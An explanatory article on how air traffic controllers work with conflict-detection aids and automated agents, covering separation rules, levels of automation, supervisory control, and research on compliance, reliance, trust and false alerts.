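# Controllers and Automated Agents in Air Traffic Control: How Their Working Relationship Affects Safety

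## What does an air traffic controller do, and what changes when an automated agent joins the work?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft from colliding and keep traffic moving. They follow aircraft on a surveillance display or from an airport tower and give pilots instructions, usually by radio. Software has long helped them by sorting and displaying information. Some now detects dangerous encounters minutes ahead, and newer systems, many of them experimental, propose instructions or issue them directly. An *agent* is software that analyses traffic and proposes or carries out actions with some independence. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI agent" about as broadly, for anything from a tool that highlights a problem and proposes a solution to a system with its own authority.

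An automated agent's effect on safety depends largely on when controllers follow it, when they overrule it, and whether they can take over when it fails. Controllers can lose the benefit of a sound proposal by rejecting it, or allow harm by letting an unsound one through. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, which means acting on what the automation signals or proposes, from *reliance*, which means not checking or acting because the automation gives no signal or seems to be working properly.

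### Sectors and separation

Controllers in towers and approach units mostly sequence aircraft for take-off and landing. Area controllers, also called en-route controllers, handle the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent, and their main task is finding and solving conflicts, according to *The Area Controller*, an article in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference. That makes area control a natural place to study software that finds and solves conflicts.

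Each area controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. An area controller writing for NATS (2015), which runs en-route control in the UK, compared the sectors to a three-dimensional jigsaw puzzle. The London centre has 32 basic sectors, which supervisors merge when traffic is light and split when it builds up. Pepper and colleagues report that 5 to 15 merged sectors are typically open at once. Two people usually run a sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots, while the planner works out solutions further ahead and phones neighbouring sectors.

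Two aircraft in en-route airspace must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one may pass directly over the other with 1,000 feet between them. These minimums vary somewhat by place and altitude. In the United States, *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for controllers, requires 5 miles in most en-route airspace but permits 3 at lower altitudes where surveillance is good enough. Above about 41,000 feet, the FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* generally raises the vertical minimum to 2,000 feet.

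An airliner with a ground speed of 500 knots covers the five-mile minimum separation in 36 seconds. Two airliners flying head-on at that speed close the same distance in 18 seconds, and the surveillance data that Pepper and colleagues describe arrive only about every six seconds. Controllers therefore have to work from predictions. A *conflict* is a pair of aircraft that will come closer than the minimum unless someone acts, and the controller's job is to find it while there is still time for a small correction.

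### One pair of aircraft, from entry to handover

Suppose two airliners are due to enter a sector at the same level, on routes that cross. Before either arrives, controllers on both sides of the boundary agree where each aircraft will be handed over, at what level and at roughly what time. They call this a coordination. Each pilot then checks in on the sector's radio frequency. If nothing else happened, the controller's only other call to each aircraft would be to send it on to the next sector.

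The controller scans the display, spending a second or two on each aircraft and trying to return to each within about a minute. Twenty aircraft make 190 possible pairs, far too many to check one by one. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* describes a shortcut in which the controller first looks for aircraft at the same level, then discards the pairs that plainly cannot meet, and calculates only for the rest.

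In the article's worked example, the slower aircraft of the remaining pair is 100 nautical miles from the crossing point and flying at 400 knots, so it will get there in 15 minutes. The faster one is 20 miles further back but flies at 460 knots, gaining a mile a minute. When the slower aircraft reaches the crossing point, the faster one will be 5 miles short of it. The pair will then breach the 5-mile legal minimum, because the distance between them keeps shrinking after the slower aircraft has passed. If the routes cross at right angles, the two aircraft will be closest about 22 seconds later, at about 3.3 miles apart.

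Once a controller has seen the conflict, solving it is comparatively easy, and there are several ways to do it. SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* sets out what each one costs:

- A level change of 1,000 feet for one aircraft works at once for a crossing pair, provided that the new level is free and the aircraft can reach it. Aircraft whose routes merge and stay merged usually need 2,000 feet, because alternate levels belong to traffic going the other way.
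- Vectoring, which means giving an aircraft a heading to fly, solves almost any conflict but usually lengthens the flight.
- A speed change disturbs the flight least but takes time to have an effect. In the example, slowing the faster aircraft by 20 knots straight away would leave about 6.7 miles at the closest point. The same instruction ten minutes later would leave about 4.5, which is too little.
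- A direct route to a point further on may save fuel, though it can create a new conflict elsewhere, and the next sector often has to agree to it.

The right way to resolve a conflict depends on the wind, the aircraft types, the surrounding traffic and how busy the controller is. Two competent controllers may well resolve the same conflict differently, and an agent may propose a third solution that is just as safe. This matters when controllers have to judge proposals they would not have made themselves.

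Say the controller turns the faster aircraft so that it passes behind the slower one. The instruction is a *clearance*, an authorisation to proceed in a stated way. The controller checks that the aircraft turns, then sends it back to its route once the two are safely past each other. At the far boundary, the controller tells each crew to call the next sector. During the change, the crew is briefly out of contact with any controller, so the aircraft must first be clear of any potential conflict, as SKYbrary's *Transfer of Communication* stresses.

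Controllers also learn to leave traffic in a state that stays safe if they do nothing more. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe this fail-safe method as the basis of all the technique that the NATS training college teaches beginners. If an aircraft needs to climb through another's level, the controller first clears it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and extends the climb only when the two have diverged. If a radio call is lost or the controller is briefly distracted, the aircraft burns some extra fuel but both stay safe. An agent that solved conflicts efficiently but without this margin would leave less time to act for a person who suddenly had to take over.

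### What software can take over

The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defined automation as a device or system that does, in part or in full, something a human operator used to do. So broad a definition covers a great deal, and researchers usually divide it by the part of the task that the software takes over. The standard division has four stages. Applied to the crossing pair, it looks like this:

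| Stage | What the software might do |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Combine radar tracks with flight plans and fade out traffic that is irrelevant to the pair |
| Analysing information | Project both flight paths and display an *alert*: under 5 miles in about 15 minutes |
| Recommending a decision | Display an *advisory*: turn the faster aircraft to pass behind the slower |
| Acting | Send the instruction to the aircraft |

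Controllers' existing tools belong mostly to the first two stages. NATS controllers have one that looks 18 minutes ahead. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for modernising air traffic management, describes another that lets controllers filter the traffic and project where the remaining aircraft will be. A "what-if" probe lets a controller test a clearance before issuing it. Carvell and colleagues write that existing tools identify potential conflicts without suggesting what to do about them, but SKYbrary describes a tactical tool in some systems that may also suggest a heading for one or both aircraft. The statement by Carvell and colleagues therefore probably describes normal practice but not every system.

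*Degree of automation* means how much of a task the automation does, from highlighting information to carrying out the action. It rises as software takes on later stages of the task or gains more authority within a stage. The National Research Council described levels of authority over decisions and actions on a ten-step scale. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 4 it suggests one course of action, at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At step 7 it acts and then informs the human. At step 10 it ignores the human.

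The Council argued that the more uncertain and risky an action's consequences are, the lower on this scale the decision to take it should stay. Passing an aircraft to the next sector has predictable consequences, but sending it a new clearance is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong.

Critics of such scales object that they treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix a division of work that should change with circumstances. Defenders reply that the level can change from moment to moment and that every designer has to decide who does what anyway. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, sides with the defenders. Their reply answers the objection about rigidity better than the one about interchangeability. But Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who set out the best-known framework in *A model for types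 and levels of human interaction with automation*, never assumed that a machine could simply take a person's place. They warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

### Approving and supervising

What the change amounts to depends largely on which of two working arrangements the designers choose.

In one arrangement, the agent proposes an instruction and the controller accepts or rejects it. This is step 5 of the Council's scale, or step 4 if the controller passes on the instruction by hand. The advisory about the crossing pair appears on the display, and neither aircraft receives the instruction until the controller agrees.

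In the other, the agent controls the traffic while the controller supervises and intervenes when necessary. This corresponds roughly to steps 6 and 7. The agent turns the faster aircraft by itself, perhaps after a pause in which the controller can stop it.

The two arrangements differ most clearly when the controller does nothing. Under the first, an unread advisory has no effect, so bad advice does no harm, but the conflict stays unsolved even if the advice was good. Under the second, the agent's action goes ahead, so the controller's inattention does no harm if the agent is right but removes the last check if it is wrong. A controller may approve bad advice under the first arrangement, while the typical danger of the second is that the controller won't notice when the agent takes a bad action or misses a necessary one.

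Engineers call the second kind of work *supervisory control*. A computer operates the process using its own sensors and actuators, while a human directs and monitors the computer. In an essay for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who did most to develop the idea, divided the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Controllers already work indirectly, since pilots fly the aircraft. Supervising an agent adds another layer between the controller and the aircraft, and the controller has to keep track of both the agent and the aircraft.

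The National Research Council found that controllers are vulnerable when they have to watch for rare and unexpected events, when their expectations shape what they see, when they project several flight paths at once, and when they must hold a lot in memory. They are strong at solving problems, especially unusual ones, and at working things out with other people. Software that projects flight paths helps with one of the weaknesses, but if it also takes over the problem solving, controllers are left watching for its rare failures, and that is one of the situations in which the council found them vulnerable.

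Regulators have begun to classify AI systems in a similar way. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, puts systems that assist people in Level 1 and what it calls human-AI teaming in Level 2. According to *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, Level 2 divides into cooperation and collaboration, and Level 3 begins with systems whose decisions humans can override.

### Tool or teammate?

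"Teaming" is now the usual word for people working with agents, and it is meant to imply more than using a tool. The National Academies define a team as an interdependent group whose members each have their own role and come together for a particular goal. An AI system can belong to a team under this definition if it takes on a role and its work and the humans' work depend on each other. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review that found 76 empirical articles on the subject, sets similar criteria: a shared objective, interdependence, and an agent with some self-direction and its own role.

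The executive and the planner show how people work together. The planner's solution has no effect until the executive issues it, and the executive relies on the planner's agreements with other sectors. They divide the work so that neither becomes overloaded. Each also adjusts to the other, often without speaking. For example, a planner who hears the executive dealing with an emergency can postpone a routine question and start clearing a path for the aircraft in trouble.

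Measured against that pair, a conflict detector is plainly a tool, because it runs the same calculation whether the controller is idle or overwhelmed. An agent that only displays advisories is not much closer to being a teammate, since the controller does nearly all the adjusting and must learn when the advisories are good and fit them into a plan. An agent that held back minor proposals during an emergency, or changed its solutions when the controller's plan changed, would be more like a teammate.

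Many people object to the word "teammate" even then. Software has no stake in the outcome, holds no licence and does not answer to an inquiry after an accident. The "shared goal" may mean only that its designers gave it an objective resembling the controller's. Calling it a colleague could also lead people to expect a colleague's common sense from it. The National Academies reply that "teammate" does not imply humanness, because people and animals make good teams. This answers the objection that software is not a person but does little to address responsibility, which stays with the controller whatever the software is called.

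Quandt (2023) argues that the National Academies' report treats a team as more than the sum of its members but offers no theory of what a human-AI team needs beyond good interaction between human and AI. If so, "teaming" is more an aim for designers than a condition anyone can yet test for. EASA's usage supports this to some extent, since the agency introduces the term alongside systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. That describes how much authority a system has, and a system can have a lot of authority without adjusting to anyone. Experimenters can at least vary and observe interdependence and adjustment, and most of the useful findings concern these, whichever term the researchers prefer.

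### Two kinds of simulator

Researchers cannot make an agent fail while it is handling real traffic to see how the controller responds, so nearly all the experimental evidence comes from simulators. These simulators fall broadly into two kinds.

Simplified simulators reduce the job to a few moving symbols, a handful of rules and often a second task to keep people busy. University students can learn them quickly, so researchers can test many people under tightly controlled conditions. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation* describes one such program, Multitask, which captured the basic functions of approach control. It had four modes, one for each stage of automation, so that experimenters could compare the stages on the same traffic.

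Realistic simulators are designed to reproduce the controller's working position, and the participants are usually professional controllers. The training simulator described by Carvell and colleagues has a radar display, paper strips for recording instructions, and people who play the pilots and answer by voice. The replica of London airspace built by Pepper and colleagues varies how fast aircraft climb and how promptly pilots respond, and can give the agent a wind forecast instead of the true wind. Some projects go beyond simulation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports real-time simulations followed by a "shadow mode" trial, in which a new tool runs alongside the operational system without controlling any aircraft.

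Carvell and colleagues blame the slow progress of automation largely on academic versions of the task, which they say leave out so much of what makes it hard that researchers and controllers are not doing the same job. They are criticizing research on algorithms, but the criticism also applies, to varying degrees, to experiments on people. A student has no habitual way of solving a conflict, so a student's reaction to an unfamiliar solution is weak evidence of how a controller with twenty years of habits would react. But a student's attention probably drifts from a dependable machine for much the same reasons as anyone else's.

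Realistic studies tend to be small because professional controllers are scarce and expensive to take off shift, and an automation failure truly surprises each of them only once. If 12 controllers each face one unexpected failure and 6 miss it, the true miss rate could statistically lie anywhere between about 21 and 79 per cent. With 100 students and 50 misses, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 per cent, but students may not behave as professional controllers do.

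## What is compliance, and when does it help?

Experiments in both kinds of simulator record how people respond when the automation gives a signal (compliance) and when it gives none (reliance). The terms come from Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings. In an early experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer had students look for a visual signal with the help of an indicator that was informative in some conditions and worthless in others. The students partly adjusted to the indicator's quality, but they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. Meyer suggested that compliance and reliance might be two dimensions of trust in a warning system.

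Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, then treated the two as forms of response to a warning system. A controller with a conflict detector complies by acting on its alerts, and relies on it by not searching for conflicts while the display is quiet. Since the detector can be right or wrong in either state, there are four cases:

| Detector | If the controller goes along with it | If the controller does not |
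|---|---|---|
| Gives an alert, and there is a conflict | The controller solves the conflict | The conflict remains unless the controller finds it some other way |
| Gives an alert, but there is no conflict | The controller makes a needless check or issues a needless turn | The controller rightly dismisses the alert |
| Is silent, and there is no conflict | The controller has time for other work | The controller spends time checking safe traffic |
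| Is silent, but there is a conflict | Nobody notices the conflict | The controller's own scan may find it |

The wisdom of complying with alerts depends on the share that are true, while the wisdom of relying on the detector's silence depends on how often silence means there is no conflict. Designers usually have to trade one against the other, because a more sensitive detector misses fewer conflicts but gives more false alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) therefore expected pilots with a sensitive detector to respond more slowly to its alerts but to spend less time watching the traffic while it was silent.

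Not everyone uses these words as Meyer does. Psychologists sometimes call both responses "dependence", and recent research on AI advice tends to use "reliance" for the choice to follow or override any recommendation. Most of what that research calls over-reliance is excessive compliance in Meyer's terms.

### Misuse and disuse

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) introduced two terms for mistakes in how operators use automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation when one should not, and *disuse* is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. Misuse can lead to errors of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong signal, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation did not report it.

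*Over-compliance* and *under-compliance* are narrower terms that describe how a single case turned out. Over-compliance means following the automation when it is wrong, and under-compliance means ignoring or rejecting it when it is right. A controller who accepts a hundred correct advisories without checking the traffic has not over-complied, though most people would call that misuse. Another controller may check an advisory properly, find nothing wrong, and still over-comply by following it because it was based on a wrong wind forecast.

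### Trust is not the same as behaviour

Compliance is behavior that an observer can count, whereas Lee and See's widely accepted definition makes trust an attitude. They define it as the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Meyer's early work described compliance and reliance as dimensions of trust, which reflects a common habit of treating what people do as a measure of what they feel.

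People's ratings of their trust in automation are only weakly related to how much they use it or agree with it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gathered 25 correlations between the two. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The correlations ranged from −0.23, in a group of 18 people, to 0.71, in a group of six. Much of that spread must be noise, but the largest study, with 360 people, also found low correlations: 0.30 for a lower degree of automation and 0.09 for a higher one.

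Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised use. A team that judged an upgrade by these ratings would probably overestimate how much users' behaviour had changed.

One reason for the gap is that controllers trust a system as a whole but decide whether to comply case by case. A controller may think highly of a tool and still reject its advisory because the pilot has just reported a thunderstorm on the proposed heading. Another may distrust the tool but follow it because there is no time to work out an alternative. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following advice, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also matter. Self-confidence may matter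 a good deal for professionals, since a veteran controller could rate a tool highly and still prefer their own judgement. In Patton's experiment with a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when they trusted it highly and had little confidence in themselves.

Pooling different groups can also produce a misleading correlation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust and agreement with the AI correlated at 0.425 across all participants. Within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations or none, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This can happen if the groups that trusted the AI more on average also agreed with it more. The pooled correlation therefore doesn't show that more trusting people within a group are more compliant.

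Trust may have more to do with checking. Patton averaged correlations between trust and how much people looked at the automation and got −0.31, so people who trusted it more tended to look at it less. This result bears mainly on reliance, and it comes from samples of only 35 and six people.

### Why a compliance rate says little about safety

Suppose an aid labels every pair of aircraft "conflict" or "no conflict", and an operator gives the final answer. Agreeing with "no conflict" is closer to reliance in Meyer's sense, but the operator sees a verdict either way and can accept or reject it, so the same arithmetic covers both. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, *a* the share of right advice that the operator follows, and *b* the share of wrong advice that the operator follows. The operator ends up with the right answer by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice:

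accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·(1 − b)

The last term works because there are only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one.

Suppose two operators each use an aid for 1,000 pairs, and the aid is right 90 per cent of the time. The selective operator follows 95 per cent of its correct advice and 45 per cent of its incorrect advice. The indiscriminate operator follows 90 per cent of both.

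| Out of 1,000 pairs | Selective operator | Indiscriminate operator |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 900) | 855 | 810 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 100) | 45 | 90 |
| **All advice followed** | **900** | **900** |
| Wrong advice rejected | 55 | 10 |
| **Right final answers** | **910** | **820** |

Two operators each comply 90 per cent of the time. One is right in 91 per cent of cases, while the other, who complies indiscriminately, is right in 82 per cent and so makes twice as many errors.

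The possible range is even wider. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that an operator who follows 90 per cent of the advice from a 90 per cent reliable aid may be right anywhere between 80 and 100 per cent of the time. If both figures are 70 per cent, the range is 40 to 100 per cent. They define over-reliance as following advice more often than the aid is right. By that definition, neither operator in the table over-relies, although one accepts nine in ten of the aid's wrong answers. Over-compliance is a more useful idea when researchers count it case by case.

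Real people can behave like the indiscriminate operator. Patton describes *probability matching*, in which people follow an aid about as often as it is right, though more often they underestimate the aid and follow it less than that. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad would do better to follow all of it and be right 90 per cent of the time, even though matching can look well adjusted. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates losses of this sort. In the example, the indiscriminate operator loses eight percentage points by following too little of the advice, and up to ten more by failing to recognise the errors.

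Accuracy alone can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two changes to the display of an aid whose advice is correct 70 per cent of the time. Each raises the accuracy of people's final decisions from 50 to 60 per cent. The first cuts compliance from 50 to 30 per cent, and all the advice that people still follow is correct. The second raises compliance to 90 per cent, but all the advice that people still reject is correct, so they no longer catch any of the aid's errors. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figures would think the changes equally good.

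### When the pair does better than the aid or the person alone

An aid working alone would be right with probability *r*. Adding the operator helps only if the formula gives more than that, which simplifies to:

(1 − r)·(1 − b) > r·(1 − a)

The operator and the aid together do better than the aid alone only if the operator rejects more wrong advice than right advice. A 90 per cent reliable aid gives nine times as much right advice as wrong, so the operator has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a piece of wrong advice as a piece of right advice. The selective operator narrowly meets this condition, rejecting 55 per cent of the wrong advice and 5 per cent of the right. With a 99 per cent reliable aid, the ratio would have to exceed 99, so an operator who rejected just 2 per cent of the right advice could not improve on the aid even by rejecting all the wrong advice.

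Schoeffer and colleagues derive a minimum level of compliance from the same reasoning. If r is the share of the aid's advice that is right, even someone who never follows wrong advice must follow more than 2r − 1 of all advice to be more accurate than the aid. That is 80 per cent for an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time and 98 per cent for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. The more accurate the aid, the less people can improve on it by overruling it. Patton notes that in experiments people often lower the joint accuracy below the aid's own.

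For the comparison with the person alone, let *h* be the operator's accuracy without the aid, and assume that it is the same for the pairs the aid gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. The aid then helps if:

r·(a − h) > (1 − r)·(h − (1 − b))

Compliance helps only when the gain from right advice outweighs the loss from wrong advice. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues measured these quantities in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. They had 24 people, mostly students, make 2,400 judgements each about whether two aircraft would come too close. For half of the judgements, an aid gave advice that was right nine times in ten. Participants were right 89 per cent of the time without the aid, 94 per cent when its advice was right and 73 per cent when its advice was wrong.

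The formula then gives a joint accuracy of about 92 per cent, slightly better than the aid's 90 and the participants' 89. Right advice raised the participants' accuracy by 5 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16, so an aid that people responded to in this way would have to be right more than about 76 per cent of the time to improve their accuracy. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75 per cent, based on earlier experiments, and report that people may keep depending on a less accurate aid even though they would do better to ignore it. The two thresholds are so close partly by luck, since people change how they respond when an aid gets worse.

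The experiment made the aid fail at random, and people judging the same kinds of pairs unaided were right 89 per cent of the time. A real aid's errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Pairs that will pass just inside or just outside the minimum are hard for both the controller and the aid, so the controller would catch fewer of the aid's errors there. But a controller who has heard a pilot ask to leave the planned route may know something that the aid does not. An operator of modest overall accuracy is useful if they make errors on different pairs from the aid.

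### When a wrong result can come from a reasonable choice

Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and who is less accurate than the aid, should always follow it. All of that person's errors will then be over-compliance. Rejecting advice blindly would mean rejecting about nine pieces of right advice for every error avoided. Strickland and colleagues similarly note that, by the usual definitions, "misuse" can occur even when an operator is making the best possible use of an aid.

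That reasoning treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If the advice is right with probability *p* in a given case, following it is better when *p* times the harm of rejecting right advice exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of following wrong advice. At *p* = 0.9, following is better as long as wrongly following does less than nine times the harm of wrongly rejecting. Alerts usually meet this condition easily, because checking a false one takes a few seconds and ignoring a true one may lead to a collision. When the system reports "no conflict", the harms are reversed, so the controller has reason to demand much more certainty before accepting the report.

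Strickland and colleagues' payment scheme shows how much the weights matter. In blocks with the aid, participants earned one point for a right answer, lost one for wrongly rejecting advice and lost nine for wrongly following it. They knew that wrongly following advice lost them far more points, but not exactly how many. At the average accuracies, a block of 600 pairs with the aid would earn about 373 points. If participants had ignored the aid and stayed at 89 per cent accuracy, they would have earned about 415. The aid therefore made them more accurate but left them worse off by the scheme's measure of harm.

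Advisories need one more change to the formula, because a conflict usually has several safe solutions. A controller who rejects a sound advisory may well issue another sound instruction, and one who rejects an unsound advisory may still get the alternative wrong. If *s* is the chance that the controller's own solution is safe, the share of safe outcomes becomes:

r·(a + (1 − a)·s) + (1 − r)·(1 − b)·s

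With *s* = 0.98 and the other figures as before, the selective operator gets about 95 per cent and the indiscriminate one about 91. Nearly all of the difference comes from *b*, because the harm comes from following unsound advisories. Rejecting sound ones takes such a controller some time and perhaps uses some fuel, but it hardly reduces safety, provided there is time to work out another solution. Both operators would also do worse than a controller who had no advisories and got 98 per cent, so an aid has to be very reliable before it makes a competent controller's solutions safer. Controllers' reasons for rejecting advisories show that people can disagree about which ones are sound.

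### Measuring compliance

The simplest measure is *acceptance*, the share of advice that people follow. It is easy to log in a simulator or a control room, but it mixes *a* with *b*. To separate them, researchers have to establish which advice was right and collect enough wrong advice to measure how often people follow it. If an aid is right 99 per cent of the time, a log of 200 advisories will contain about two wrong ones. Researchers could use that log to get a good estimate of how often the controller follows right advice, but they would learn almost nothing about how often the controller follows wrong advice, on which safety mostly depends.

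Acceptance also includes cases where the controller would have done the same thing without the advice. A controller who was already about to turn the faster aircraft "accepts" an advisory to turn it. Researchers can deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used this method. It shows how often people who were wrong at first switch to right advice, and how often people who were right at first reject wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may stick to their first answer, and that many real decisions don't include a step where people answer before seeing advice. A controller may have planned a solution long before an alert appears, or may never have looked at the pair of aircraft. Because 20 of the 22 experiments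 used lay people or crowd workers, they are a better guide to methods than to how professional controllers behave.

A yes-or-no record of compliance works badly when a controller modifies the advice. If an advisory proposes a 40-degree turn and the controller issues a 30-degree turn to the same aircraft, a strict log would record a rejection, although the advice may have shaped the whole solution. The usual alternative is *weight of advice*, the distance someone moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. A controller who had planned a 20-degree turn and moved to 30 would score 0.5. The score measures how much influence the advice had, but not whether that influence was good, and it is undefined when the first answer and the advice are the same.

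*Response time* can reveal effects that acceptance misses. In the experiment by Strickland and colleagues, wrong advice slowed people even when they resisted it. Their correct answers took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds for matching pairs without advice. Right advice made almost no difference to their speed. But a delay can mean careful checking, confusion or a busy moment, and a fast acceptance may come from a controller who didn't look or from one who had found the same solution a minute earlier. Wickens and Colcombe also point out that predictions of a conflict become more reliable as the aircraft get closer, so a later response can be more accurate.

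Researchers can observe *checking behaviour* more directly by tracking where people look or which details they open. In *RelEYEance* (2025), people monitored a process using alarms suggested by an AI. Their eye movements as they verified the alarms distinguished appropriate reliance from over- and under-reliance, and the resulting model could detect both kinds of error during the task. Such measures can identify a controller who accepts a hundred sound advisories without looking, even though that controller's acceptance record would be perfect. But a controller can look at an aircraft's label without taking in the level it shows, and eye-tracking does not detect what a controller has remembered or heard over the radio.

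*Ratings* of trust, confidence or usefulness are the easiest measures to collect. Patton cites a review that found more than 30 ways of measuring trust alone. Ratings can show whether people want a tool and why they dislike it, but they are a poor guide to what people will do with a particular piece of advice. Strickland and colleagues asked participants about trust after the last session and found no significant link between their answers and how much the aid had helped or harmed each person. With only 24 participants, however, the study could have detected only a strong link.

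## How do people respond to warnings that are often false or that contradict a colleague?

Controllers work with an automated warning every day, the *short-term conflict alert*, so evidence about whether they comply with it comes from control rooms as well as laboratories. The software uses radar and other surveillance data on each aircraft's position, height and speed to project its flight path, usually no more than about two minutes ahead, and alerts the controller if two aircraft are about to come too close. The controller normally decides how to resolve the conflict.

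The tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport has a version of conflict alert that runs three calculations at the same time, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. One detects aircraft on converging straight paths, another detects conflicts that involve a manoeuvre, and the third detects aircraft that are already close together. If any of them detects a conflict, the controller hears a tone and sees "CA" flashing beside both aircraft, and the display lists the pair's call signs.

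Designers must decide how dangerous a situation has to look before an alert sounds. An aircraft climbing towards another's level may be about to stop 1,000 feet below it, as the controller has instructed, or about to climb through it. The two cases look the same on the radar track alone until late, so a system that warns early of the dangerous climbs will also sound some alerts for aircraft that are about to level off as instructed.

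### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict, and a detector gives an alert for 95 per cent of the conflicts and 5 per cent of the safe pairs. The controller gets 68 alerts, of which 19 are true and 49 are false, so only 28 per cent of the alerts are true. The absence of an alert is much more reliable, since only one of the 932 pairs without an alert is in conflict.

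The detector classifies 95 per cent of aircraft pairs correctly, but 72 per cent of its alerts are false because safe pairs are 49 times as common as conflicts. If only 2 in every 1,000 pairs were conflicts, fewer than 4 per cent of its alerts would be true.

A designer can reduce the false alerts by raising the threshold, at the price of more misses. *Signal detection theory*, the standard mathematical treatment, assumes that the software gives each pair a danger score and that the scores of safe and conflicting pairs overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example could also work at the other two settings shown here:

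| Threshold | Conflicts caught (of 20) | False alerts (from 980 safe pairs) | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About 17 | About 10 | 63% |
| Middle | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Low | 19.8 on average | About 164 | 11% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one produces about 144 extra false alerts for each extra conflict caught. That may still be worthwhile, since a false alert wastes a few seconds and a missed conflict can kill hundreds of people. But this reasoning depends on controllers taking the hundredth alert as seriously as the first. They may instead respond slowly to true alerts, or not at all, because so many earlier ones were false, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*.

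### False alerts and misses in the laboratory

Wickens and Colcombe expected a more sensitive detector to lower compliance and raise reliance. They tested this in two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor inside a target, a rough stand-in for flying. They also watched a small traffic display in the corner of the screen. A new aircraft appeared there every ten seconds, and the pilots clicked on any that would pass within 3 miles.

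Participants in both experiments had help from an alert that was right about three-quarters of the time. For every 80 aircraft, it made 10 misses and 10 false alerts in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alerts in the second.

The pilots did better with the second system. Their tracking error was about 11 per cent lower, which fits the idea that people who expect few misses spend less time checking the traffic. They also became far better at telling conflicts from safe passes. On the researchers' scale, the improvement is equivalent to going from about 83 to about 95 per cent correct on each. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain a gain this large, though part of it may have arisen because the pilots responded more slowly and so had more information.

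The cry-wolf effect was small. People responded about a second more slowly with the system that gave more false alerts, but only when the tracking task was easy or when the alert had a middle "maybe" level. With all conditions combined, response times did not differ significantly.

If false alerts affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance, the change in threshold should have lowered compliance and raised reliance. To test this, the researchers timed the pilots' responses to conflicts that the alert caught, where a quick response suggests compliance, and to conflicts that it missed, where a slow response suggests reliance. Compliance and reliance both rose with the two-level alert and both fell slightly with the three-level alert.

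People's responses to a detector's alarms and to its silence therefore do not look independent, though the evidence is weak. The paper's discussion contradicts its results on whether reliance rose or fell, different people took part in the two experiments, and the two-level alert was slightly more accurate in the second. The earlier experiments that Wickens and Colcombe cite also gave conflicting results on whether a system that misses more conflicts harms people's other work. A link would not be surprising, because someone who sees a detector make an obvious mistake may doubt the detector as a whole and trust both its alarms and its silence less.

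A more basic difficulty is that even the system with many false alerts gave true alerts far more often than the detector in the worked example. About 70 per cent of its alerts were true, because roughly half of the aircraft were in conflict. Wickens and Colcombe recommended a low threshold based on their results, but warned against extending the advice to settings where conflicts are rare and most alerts are false, which is the case in air traffic control.

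### Do controllers stop listening?

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in real traffic. They used radar data surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the pair lost separation. Of the alerts, 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts or respond late to them more often, and losses of separation were not more common there. The cry-wolf effect therefore seemed to be absent. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

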